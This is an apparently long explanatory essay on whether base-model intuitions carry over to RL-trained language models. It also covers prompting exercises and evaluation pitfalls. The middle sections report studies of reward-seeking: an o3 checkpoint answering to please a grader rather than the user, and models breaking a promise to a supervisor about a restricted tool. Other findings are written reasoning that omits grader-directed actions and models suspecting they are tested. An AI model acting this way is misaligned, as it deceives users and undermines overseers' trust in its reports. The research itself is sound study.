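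Opinions about whether the account is becoming less accurate are still based largely on experience. Marks and colleagues did not sense that it became worse at predicting behaviour during 2025, although developers greatly expanded post-training that year. nostalgebraist argued in an April 2026 post, labelled "some subjective observations", that assistant personas seemed "increasingly incoherent".

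## Which intuitions still hold for reasoning-trained models

Marks and colleagues thought it plausible that larger-scale post-training would make the persona account less useful. Developers have since scaled up post-training. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, estimates that reinforcement learning now generally takes more computing than pretraining. The model Beam, for example, was pretrained for under four weeks on 6,144 processors, then trained with reinforcement learning for four weeks on about 10,500 of the same kind, which took at least 1.7 times as much processor time.

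The simulator view combines several expectations, and reinforcement learning could undermine some without affecting others. Someone used to base models expects the context to determine which character speaks, and expects repeated samples to show the range of people who might have written the text. They attribute aims to the characters rather than the model and treat written reasoning as something a character says.

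### Context still selects the speaker

Without a chat template, many chat models still treat a prompt as part of some document. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, continued a request for a cat poem as a notebook file. This can happen even inside the template. Marks and colleagues sent Claude Opus 4.5 a message containing only "{prompt}", which programmers use as a placeholder. The model replied with the rest of a Python script for sending requests to Anthropic's models. Such scripts often contain the same speaker labels as Anthropic's dialogue format, so the text fitted both a conversation and code.

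Marks and colleagues report that chat models' continuations outside dialogues usually look very similar to a base model's, but they give no rates. Šekrst's small chat model spoke as an AI much less often without its template, which is consistent with this. The biased coin flips are an exception, because the Assistant's preferences affected a sentence that belonged to the user.

Evidence from the models' activations also suggests that much of the base model remains after post-training. Researchers can break these activations down into features, each of which responds to a recognisable kind of content. In one comparison that Marks and colleagues cite, under 1% of the features were specific to the post-trained model. Many of the new features they describe concern refusals, questions about the model's emotions, or the template's control tokens. However, a few features can have a large effect,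 and features from pretraining may be easier for researchers to find.

These models had been through several kinds of post-training, so they don't show what reinforcement learning does by itself. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans used reinforcement learning to train a model on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game where each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. The model learned to betray a cooperative opponent. It also became more selfish in the Dictator Game, where one player decides how to divide a sum of money, and on two measures of social attitudes.

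This fits the persona rule, since someone who exploits a friendly partner is probably selfish elsewhere too. The reward depended only on the model's payoff, so training could have this effect without examples written by a selfish person.

If context selects the speaker, a character that developers train in one setting may not appear in another. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., May 2026) reports more success with older Claude models. A model trained to advise people on ethical dilemmas almost never misbehaved on a test where it faced fictional dilemmas itself. Training on cases like those in the test also raised the test score, but did not improve results in separate audits.

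The persona account may explain this. Good advice to someone else is evidence of the adviser's values, but someone could also answer a test case correctly by having learned which answer is expected.

### Samples stop matching the training text

Researchers can measure one version of the idea that samples are spread over many authors. A base model should produce each continuation about as often as it would appear in the training text. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) tested this with problems in which a model tries to open a chest with a key and can switch to a hammer if the key fails. Base models that had seen enough of these problems in training were off by less than two percentage points on average.

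Suppose that after two failures with the key, the next attempt needs the hammer 70% of the time and the key 30%. A base model that matches these proportions chooses the hammer in 70% of samples and succeeds 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. Always choosing the hammer succeeds 70% of the time, so reinforcement learning pushes the model towards this. In the experiments, reinforcement learning closed 74% to 95% of the gap in reward between the base model and the best possible policy. The trained model favoured the choice with the highest expected reward, so its samples no longer reflected how often each tool was right.

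Reinforcement learning can also make a useful but rare choice rarer. If a model chooses the hammer 0.1% of the time, only about 1.6% of batches of 16 attempts will include it. In the other batches, training can reward only the key, which usually works. When the base models rarely switched, this training removed between a quarter and a half of the probability they had given to the hammer.

Most reasoning models also train on demonstrations, which reduced the variety of the Olmo 3 reasoning model's outputs far more than reinforcement learning did. So how often a reasoning-trained model's samples express an opinion is poor evidence of how many people hold it.

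Different training runs can still produce very different characters. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained the same small Qwen chat model 60 times on the same prompts in the same order. After each answer, the model chose its own reward from 0 to 9. In half the runs, Zhong asked the model what reward it wanted to give itself, and in the other half, Zhong asked it to grade its response.

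Before training, the model always identified itself as Qwen3.5 and denied having feelings. The 60 trained versions all differed. One claimed human-like feelings, another wrote that it loved the universe, and another produced strings of hyphenated words. Most answered different questions fairly consistently, so sampling one version a thousand times would reveal almost nothing about the other 59.

Zhong calls this mostly a toy project. Many of the trained models said yes to any question, so their claims about feelings are hard to interpret. The project still suggests that a study of how a training method affects character should include more than one run.

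### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

If post-training only draws out abilities that the base model already has, base-model intuitions should transfer well. One way to test this is to give the base model and the trained model many attempts at each problem and count the problems each solves at least once. Yue et al. (2025), cited in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, found that base models did better than models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards when both had many attempts.

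An invented example with 100 problems shows how this can happen:

| Model | Problems within its reach | Chance of success per attempt | Solved in one attempt | Solved in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 90 | 10% | 9 | 90 |
| After reinforcement learning | 70 | 95% | 67 | 70 |

Here, training has made the model much more reliable on 70 problems and lost 20 that the base model could sometimes solve.

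The Olmo 3 results on the GSM8K mathematics problems show the gain in reliability but no such loss. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, all versions, including the base model, solved between 94% and 97% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts. The base model was far less reliable on a single attempt.

This is good evidence that the base model could already do school mathematics, but it doesn't show whether the same is true of harder tasks. Counting a problem as solved if any of many attempts succeeds also gives credit for lucky guesses. If 100 whole numbers are equally plausible answers, 64 random guesses will include the right one 47% of the time. Checking the working as well as the answer would reduce this problem.

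Marks and colleagues cite two other results from 2025 that point in different directions. Guo et al. found that language models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were uncommon in their pretraining data, which suggests that post-training adds little. Donoway et al. found that small pretrained models seemed to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch when fine-tuned on them. Both results can hold, because a method may teach some skills but not others. They also concern further training in general, so they are only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning.

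Part of the dispute is about what counts as a new ability. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps and a base model gets each step right half the time, so it completes the proof about once in a million attempts (0.5²⁰). If training raises the success rate to 97% per step, the model completes the proof in 54% of attempts. One researcher can say the model could already do every step, while another can say it could not write the proof before training. Both are right, but the second point matters more to anyone using the model.

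*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* suggests a middle position, in which reinforcement learning needs some successes from the base model but can have effects beyond them. In its experiments, reinforcement learning taught models a general skill of switching when the usual choice fails, as long as switching succeeded often enough during training. The models then applied the skill to rules for which they had never tried the action they needed.

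The question is harder to settle with public models because developers now include written-out reasoning in midtraining. Lambert considers it unclear whether a "true base model", with little ability to reason in writing, still exists, even inside AI companies.

### Reward-seeking and the question of aims

Janus's argument that GPT-3 had no aims of its own depended on the fact that pretraining never samples the model's text. Reinforcement learning samples that text and rewards its results, so the argument does not apply to reasoning-trained models.

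Networks can learn to pursue goals without simulating anyone. Marks and colleagues give the example of programs that reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go without training on records of human games. They expect language models to develop differently, because pretraining has already taught them to simulate people with goals. Training tends to adapt what is already there, as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones for different uses in different vertebrates.

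The router view still allows for other goals. A model rewarded for keeping users engaged might learn to switch characters until one holds the user's attention, even if none of the characters wants this.

The most direct experiments so far concern reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader will reward and acts on that belief. The grader is whatever scores the model's output, such as a program that runs tests on its code. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives an example from a late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3. The user asked for an odd number, but stray text in the prompt mentioned a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

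Such examples are striking but hard to count, because a capable model may recognise a note about a grader as a test. The researchers therefore used training to change what the model believed. They generated thousands of articles, memos and textbook passages about what different parties prefer, and trained the model to predict them. In one set of documents, OpenAI's grader rewards a habit while users prefer the opposite. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. The habits were neutral choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks.

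The researchers trained one copy of the model on each set and compared how often the copies showed the habit f:

gap = R(grader wants f, users do not) − R(users want f, grader does not)

R is the share of programs that show the habit. If R is 70% in the first copy and 30% in the second, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour.

The documents have to describe two parties with conflicting preferences. In early trials with documents about only one party, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law favoured a certain style and inferred that the leadership must want it too. Researchers therefore could not tell from the measurement whether the model was trying to please the leadership or follow the law.

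To check the method, the researchers trained three models, each to please users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps correctly showed whom each model had learned to please. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the study, also describes tests on two models that Redwood Research had trained to exploit flaws in grading. One model's average gap was 33 points before that training and 86 after. The other model's gap changed far less, which matched Redwood's impression of how well it had learned the behaviour.

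Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to several checkpoints from one o3 training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during training. Gaps between the other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. It is therefore unlikely that later checkpoints simply absorbed the documents better, since that should have widened the other gaps too.

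They also tested a choice between honesty and finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but it could not complete the task without that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

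The difference in the rate of broken promises between the two beliefs rose from 16 to 78 percentage points. Believing that the grader rewarded finishing the task multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the earlier checkpoint and by 68 at the later one.

This is strong evidence that the later checkpoint's honesty depended on its beliefs about the grader. The evidence that this dependence grew during training is weaker, because it comes from a single run and the trend varied between tests. The documents also affected more than the intended belief. At the earlier checkpoint, both sets of documents made broken promises much rarer, perhaps because all the documents drew attention to honesty.

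The study does not show whether the aim belongs to the model or to the Assistant. A student who writes whatever the examiner wants is a familiar character, and rewarding a model for satisfying graders could make the Assistant more like that student. The researchers' definition covers both a model that values approval for its own sake and one that wants it for some other purpose. The result is therefore evidence against assuming that the Assistant wants what its users want, but only weak evidence for aims outside any character.

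There is some evidence that reinforcement learning builds on existing representations. *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* found nearly opposite internal directions for positive and negative reward in models trained in mazes. The negative direction was linked to backtracking, refusal and uncertainty in other text. Both directions had similar effects in the models before maze training, so the maze training did not create them. However, they could have come from earlier post-training instead of pretraining.

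### Why a trait can spread without being the target

A trait can become more common in training even if nobody rewards it, provided that it tends to occur in answers that score well. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the change in a trait's frequency is:

change = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if not, w is the answer's reward, and w̄ is the average reward across all answers. The covariance Cov(w, z) is positive if the average reward for answers with the trait is above w̄.

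Suppose half of a model's answers include reasoning about what the grader wants, and these succeed 60% of the time, while the others succeed 50% of the time. Dividing the covariance between this trait and reward, 0.025, by the average reward, 0.55, gives an increase of about 0.045, so the trait's share rises from 50% to 54.5%. If the success rates stay the same, the share reaches 86% after ten such rounds. Real training updates are more complicated, but the paper's toy simulation showed the same pattern. Selection cannot spread a trait that no answer shows.

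Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, presents a framework for measuring such pressures. It predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* proposes a similar hypothesis based on a toy model in which reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it starts out very rare, as long as training is varied enough.

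Suppose a model receives 1,000 rewards spread evenly over 100 kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind of task can earn at most 10 of those rewards, while working out what the grader scores highly could help with all 1,000.

But doing what the user asked is also useful in nearly every environment. Varied training alone doesn't favor reward-seeking over it, because both strategies earn the same reward whenever the grader rewards what the user wanted. Reward-seeking gains an advantage where the grader makes mistakes, so better grading should weaken the pressure toward it even if the training stays varied.

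Models can also be described without reference to characters. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) suggests describing them by their cognitive patterns, which are computations that influence a model's actions and can gain or lose influence during training. One such pattern could be considering what the grader will reward, and it might operate whichever character is speaking. The persona account would then be incomplete even if every passage still sounded like a recognisable person.

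### Written reasoning as speech or as working

When a base model writes "Let me check that", it is continuing a text in which someone checks something. Wang and colleagues' experiments with "Okay" and "Chicken" suggest that written reasoning starts out as a kind of document the model has learned to continue. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards then usually bases the reward only on the final result, so it strengthens whatever reasoning leads to correct answers, whether or not that reasoning still sounds like a person thinking.

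Marks and colleagues leave open whether a model treats its reasoning text as the Assistant's thoughts or as a calculation that helps produce the Assistant's reply. The persona account predicts that the text will remain readable in the first case, but makes no such prediction in the second.

The reasoning contributes to the answers. When researchers made the Olmo 3 reasoning model skip it, accuracy fell by 18% on GSM8K and 32% on geometry problems, though the quality of its stories hardly changed. This result is consistent with both interpretations, because a person who thinks aloud also solves problems better than one who has to answer immediately.

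A model's written reasoning may be incomplete. In Højmark and colleagues' tests for reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints wrote about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. At least 7% of the transcripts therefore contained such an action without any reasoning about the grader. The researchers also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading.

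Characters in novels also leave things unsaid, so these omissions do not rule out the speech interpretation. But they mean that researchers cannot treat silence about a motive as evidence that the motive is absent.

The reasoning may also stop fitting the character in the scene. An employee in an invented office has no reason to wonder who is scoring the scenario, but some models write about this at length. OpenAI reports that by the end of one training run focused on capabilities, such reasoning was sometimes so elaborate that its researchers struggled to tell whether the model thought it was in training. The speaker might be better described as a different character from the one in the prompt, an AI that suspects it is being tested. Of the four expectations, the least safe to carry over from base models is that written reasoning gives a full account of a character's thoughts.

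### Comparing checkpoints on the same prompts

Researchers can test these intuitions on model families whose developers publish the intermediate checkpoints. Olmo 3 is a good choice because it also includes models trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without demonstrations. The procedure is as follows:

1. Collect the base model and the checkpoints after demonstrations, preference training and reinforcement learning. Add a version trained only by reinforcement learning, and the last checkpoint before midtraining if it is available.
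2. Give every checkpoint the same prompts as plain text. Run the post-trained checkpoints again with their chat template, and keep the two sets of results separate.
3. Take the same precautions as when testing a Loom finding: fix the criteria in advance, sample at a temperature of 1 without truncation, and ask someone who does not know which checkpoint wrote each text to score the results.
4. Generate at least 200 continuations per prompt. With 200 from each of two models, a difference between rates near 50% has to be about ten percentage points to stand out from chance. For smaller differences, compare token probabilities.
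5. Repeat the comparison on another model family or training run.

The table gives a test for each intuition:

| Intuition | Test | Result in favour | Result against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context sets the character | Continue half-finished letters, forum pages and scripts | Each text keeps its own voice after reinforcement learning | Assistant-like advice replaces the original voice |
| Samples spread over many authors | Complete survey answers on matters of taste | The mix of answers stays close to the base model's | One answer takes over, although none is correct |
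| The model has no aims of its own | Predict coin flips that decide between two tasks, in dialogues and in stories | Any lean changes with the character's preferences | The same lean appears whoever is speaking |
| Written reasoning is the character's speech | Give the same problem to speakers with different knowledge and opinions | The reasoning and the answer both change with the speaker | The answer changes but the reasoning does not |

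Comparing neighbouring checkpoints helps identify the cause of assistant-like advice. If the advice first appears after training on demonstrations, reinforcement learning did not introduce it, though it may have made it more common. If the advice also appears in the version trained only by reinforcement learning, demonstrations are not necessary for it. Comparing the checkpoints before and after midtraining shows whether the base model had already learned it from data the developers chose.

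Researchers who can train models themselves can separate the causes better. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) takes checkpoints saved during pretraining and trains each on mathematics problems in three ways: by reinforcement learning alone, on correct solutions alone, and on solutions followed by reinforcement learning. Running the four tests on the resulting models would show whether a change in character depends on the training method, and how much pretraining has to come first.

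The test for aims needs an extra control, because a bias in the predicted coin flips could come from the Assistant's preference affecting other text. The researcher can rewrite the dialogue so that the assistant in it openly prefers the other task. If the bias reverses, the preference belongs to the character. If the bias stays the same and also appears in stories with no assistant, an aim outside the characters becomes more plausible. The Assistant's usual preferences might still be too strong for a few lines of text to override, so the researcher should also try longer descriptions and several different characters.

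## Practising the skill and testing it

People learn to prompt base models much as they learn to forecast, by writing down what they expect and comparing it with what happens. Without a written prediction, almost any continuation looks reasonable afterwards, so the learner gets little feedback.

### Five exercises with a small open model

A computing lab exercise from Calvin University makes a good first session. Students give the base version of Qwen2.5-0.5B, which fits on free online GPUs, short prompts for trivia, arithmetic, translation and code. The model may continue "The capital of France is" as a travel article, so students add sentences giving the capitals of Michigan and England above it and note what changes. Later they switch to the chat version.

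For the rest of the course, the smaller Olmo 3 Base model is a better choice. It needs about 14 gigabytes of memory, and its later checkpoints are public. The Qwen2.5 models that Liu and colleagues tested answered every bare question, so they give little practice with a model that wanders off. The exercises get harder as they go:

1. Predict the continuation before sampling. Write 20 openings, such as half a recipe or a forum complaint. For each one, note the likely genre and speaker, and guess what percentage of continuations will have some specific feature. Then generate 100 and count.
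2. Repair a failing prompt by changing one thing at a time. One Calvin problem asks how many apples remain after someone buys ten, gives away four, buys five and eats one. Students then add "Let's think step by step. After I bought the apples, I had". This changes two things, because it asks for steps and also starts the working. Testing each half separately shows which one helps.
3. Obtain one output by three framings. A definition of inflation for children could come from a school glossary, a lesson transcript or a list of sample definitions. Predict which will work best, then judge 20 samples of each by the same criterion.
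4. Guess token probabilities, then measure them. After "Grass is green, egg yolk is", how likely are "yellow", "orange" and "white"? Change the first half of the sentence and guess again.
5. Predict how the base and chat versions will differ. Give both the same plain text, and the chat model its template as well. Write down the size of each expected difference as well as its direction.

The egg yolk prompt comes from *The case for becoming a black-box investigator of language models* (Buck, 2022), which recommends studying models through their behaviour, as psychologists study people. A commenter, William_S, suggested the first exercise. Buck replied that such predictions might be too high-level, and preferred questions like how much less reliably a model repeats a name from 100 tokens back than from 50. A learner can answer such questions with the method in exercise 4.

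### Scoring the predictions

For percentages, the simplest score is the average gap between the guess and the result. It needs something to compare it with, such as the score of someone who always guesses 50%. These numbers are invented:

| Feature of the continuation | Guess | Measured | Gap in points | Gap if the guess is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers a bare question | 40% | 55% | 15 | 5 |
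| Forum reply disagrees with the first post | 60% | 74% | 14 | 24 |
| Recipe gives an oven temperature | 80% | 88% | 8 | 38 |
| Letter ends within 200 tokens | 30% | 12% | 18 | 38 |
| Speaker claims to be an AI | 5% | 1% | 4 | 49 |
| Average | | | 12 | 31 |

The learner in this example easily beats the constant guess, but anyone who cooks knows that recipes often give a temperature, so a fairer comparison is with a friend who has never used a base model. The learner did worst relative to the constant guess on the bare question, the item that depends most on knowing base models.

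Token probabilities can differ by factors of thousands, so it is better to score them by ratio:

error in bits = |log₂(guess / measured)|

A guess of 10% for a token with a probability of 2.5% is wrong by two bits. If the average error falls over several weeks on new prompts, the learner is improving.

A supervisor can set three standards. First, the learner should write down predictions before running anything and score all of them, including the badly wrong ones. Second, prompts should work on inputs the learner did not use while writing them. Third, someone who has the prompt, checkpoint, settings and criterion, but has not seen the result, should get about the same figure. If two people count the same samples differently, the criterion is too vague.

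Fresh inputs matter because the best of many prompts may have scored well by luck. Suppose a learner tests ten prompts on 20 inputs each, and every prompt has a 50% chance of working on any input. The chance that at least one prompt succeeds on 14 or more inputs is about 45%, assuming the results are independent. On 20 new inputs, that prompt would probably succeed on about ten.

### What 12 successes in 20 can show

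Beginners often treat a result such as 12 successes in 20 samples as a success rate of 60%. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for a 95% confidence interval, shows how uncertain that figure is:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate of 0.6, n is 20 and z is 1.96. The interval runs from about 39% to 78%, so the prompt may fail more often than it works. With 60 successes in 100, the interval is 50% to 69%, and with 240 in 400 it is 55% to 65%.

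Comparisons between prompts are less certain still. Suppose an edit raises the number of successes from 8 to 12 out of 20. If both versions worked half the time, their counts would still differ by at least four in about 27% of such comparisons. The learner should generate more samples before keeping the edit.

### Taking a failed prompt for a missing ability

More samples do not help if the prompt itself is the problem. The commonest error of judgement is to conclude that a model lacks an ability when the prompt failed to bring it out. Liu and colleagues tested one base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on five sets of mathematics problems in four formats:

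| Format | Average score |
|---|---|
| Bare question | 38.2% |
| Qwen's mathematics template | 26.5% |
| Four worked examples | 23.8% |
| Conversation with a reasoning assistant | 0.0% |

Someone who tried only the last format could easily have decided that the model knew no mathematics.

Sometimes the model answers correctly but the scoring program fails to recognise the answer. Chandak and colleagues (2025), in *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM*, examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning. Most reported base-model scores well below those in other published tests, which made the gains from training look larger. A reader objected that better scoring might raise the trained models' scores by the same amount. The researchers agreed that rescoring both would be ideal, but said the trained models were not available as far as they knew.

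Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, ran this check on available models. In one example, the base model Qwen2.5-7B ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." The version trained by reinforcement learning gave the same answer but put the letter in a box, using a typesetting command common in mathematics. On 500 science questions, the measured gain in accuracy from training was 30.6 points when only boxed answers were counted, but 9.8 points when answers in either form were counted in the same outputs.

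Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models and three multiple-choice tests, 82% of the reported gain came from the answer's format. The estimate was 77% when language models read the responses without seeing the answer key. But in a 32-billion-parameter pair trained by another method, almost none of the gain came from format.

A limit on output length can also hide an ability. In *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), between a tenth and a third of the gain from reinforcement learning came from problems that the base model never solved but on which it left some samples unfinished. When allowed 64,000 tokens, the base models solved under half of those problems that the trained models got right, so the length limit explained only part of the difference.

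Reading the raw outputs is the best protection against such mistakes. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a scoring program that treated the last option mentioned in a response as the model's answer. If a model answered and then explained why the other options were wrong, the program recorded one of those options instead. In one test, this gave a fine-tuned model a false lead of 29.8 points. The researchers believed and wrote up this result and three other faulty ones before withdrawing them.

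Before reporting that a model lacks an ability, a learner should read at least 20 outputs, check the scoring by hand, raise the length limit and try two other formats. Even then, the conclusion should cover only what was tested. If 200 attempts with one prompt all fail, the success rate for that prompt is probably below 1.5%, but another prompt might do better.

### Taking a chosen sample for typical behaviour

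The opposite error is to assume from one impressive output that the model usually writes like that. This is especially tempting after a Loom session, because the user has chosen every passage.

Automatic tests can lead to the same mistake. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) describes a base model that solved every problem in a probability test set at least once in 8,192 attempts. The set had only 30 distinct answers, so lucky guesses could explain this result. The learner should therefore report the share of attempts that succeed.

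People also generalise too far from one task to another. For *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 judgements. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw its response to a different question, and could then change their estimate. The researchers used the judgements to model how people generalise, and found that where mistakes have serious consequences, short interactions make people overconfident about the largest models.

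A model might be able to do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Someone who had seen it do the harder kind of calculus would naturally trust it with the easier one. A learner who finds that a model can do something surprising should therefore test a few related tasks before describing the ability in general terms.

### Does hands-on practice improve research?

Several experienced alignment researchers think so. Buck, who worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that people who study a model's internals need to know which behaviours are worth explaining, and that someone who has spent a long time with the model can tell them. Such a person could also help find inputs that lead a model to misbehave. Buck would not rely on this alone to prevent AI systems from being deceptive.

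*Tips for empirical alignment research*, by Ethan Perez, recommends sending 10 to 100 messages to various models before building anything. The next step is to add one to ten excellent examples to the prompt. Training comes later, and reinforcement learning is generally a last resort. Perez recommends this order because a single message can sometimes rule out an idea that would otherwise take a long training run to test. This is useful advice from someone who has supervised many projects, but it doesn't measure what practice achieves.

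Existing measurements are less encouraging. In Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, 60 people read web pages one token at a time and guessed what came next. They were right 29% of the time on average, compared with 56% for GPT-3. Even a model with 125 million parameters beat every participant. Seven of them each made more than 500 guesses, which took roughly five hours, and still scored between 26% and 32%.

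Part of the gap may come from unfamiliar tokens, since it shrank considerably when the researchers counted only whole words. The players were also predicting text by human authors, whereas a prompter predicts what a model will write, and usually only its genre or general content. The study doesn't show that the exercises are useless, but it suggests that a learner should not expect to match a model token by token, and that a model's output may depend on clues the prompt's author never noticed.

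In *Prompt Coach*, Mehra, Singi and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can learn to write better prompts for code. Fifteen professional developers spent an hour with a program that asked questions about the weak points in their prompts. Their average score then rose from 63 to 72 out of 100 on new tasks. The largest gains were in stating constraints and saying how the code should handle errors, while clarity did not improve.

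The study had no control group, and a language model scored the prompts on the same qualities that the program had taught. The developers may have learned to write prompts that scored higher without getting better code. The study also used a chat model, which follows stated constraints more reliably than a base model may.

People may also learn faster if they can see inside the model. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) asked 246 people to judge a chatbot's traits, such as empathy and sycophancy, before and after ten-minute conversations. Those who saw a display based on the model's activations judged the traits more accurately than those who saw only text. However, the researchers took the correct answers from the same activations, so the display partly revealed the answers.

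None of these studies tests whether practice with base models leads to better alignment research. A convincing experiment would randomly assign newcomers to the five exercises or to the same number of hours of other training. Both groups would then predict the results of unpublished experiments on an unfamiliar model. The best evidence so far is that long practice has led people to find real effects, such as mode collapse, although Janus at first attributed it to the wrong kind of training.

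### The case for spending the time elsewhere

Critics can accept all this and still think base models are a poor use of a researcher's time. The public uses chat models and agents, and the strongest of these have no public base version. Habits learned on a base model can mislead researchers when they study these other systems, for instance about whether written reasoning is complete. A program can also generate and sort thousands of outputs in the time a person takes to read fifty.

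Some prominent researchers have moved in this direction. Nanda's *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes how an interpretability team gave up ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models and turned to tasks with testable results on today's models. Hughes and Perez's *Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows* advises new researchers on tools for running experiments faster. Perez gives "getting ideas to work quickly" a 70% weight when describing what makes a strong collaborator.

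But Perez's own list of steps starts with messages sent by hand. The disagreement is therefore mostly about which model to practise on and when to stop. The answer depends on the research question:

- Base models are the right choice for finding out whether a behaviour was there before post-training, for simulating varied people, or for testing the simulator and persona views.
- If the question is whether a deployed assistant or agent will deceive its users or misuse a tool, the researcher should practise on that system, with the same tools and instructions it has in use.
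- Automated experiments are best once the researcher knows what to count. Before that, they can measure the wrong thing very precisely, as the scoring errors show.

Someone who plans to work on agents could reasonably spend a week or two on the exercises and return to a base model later, when they need to know where a behaviour came from. A researcher who compares training stages has reason to continue longer, as long as their predictions on new prompts keep improving.
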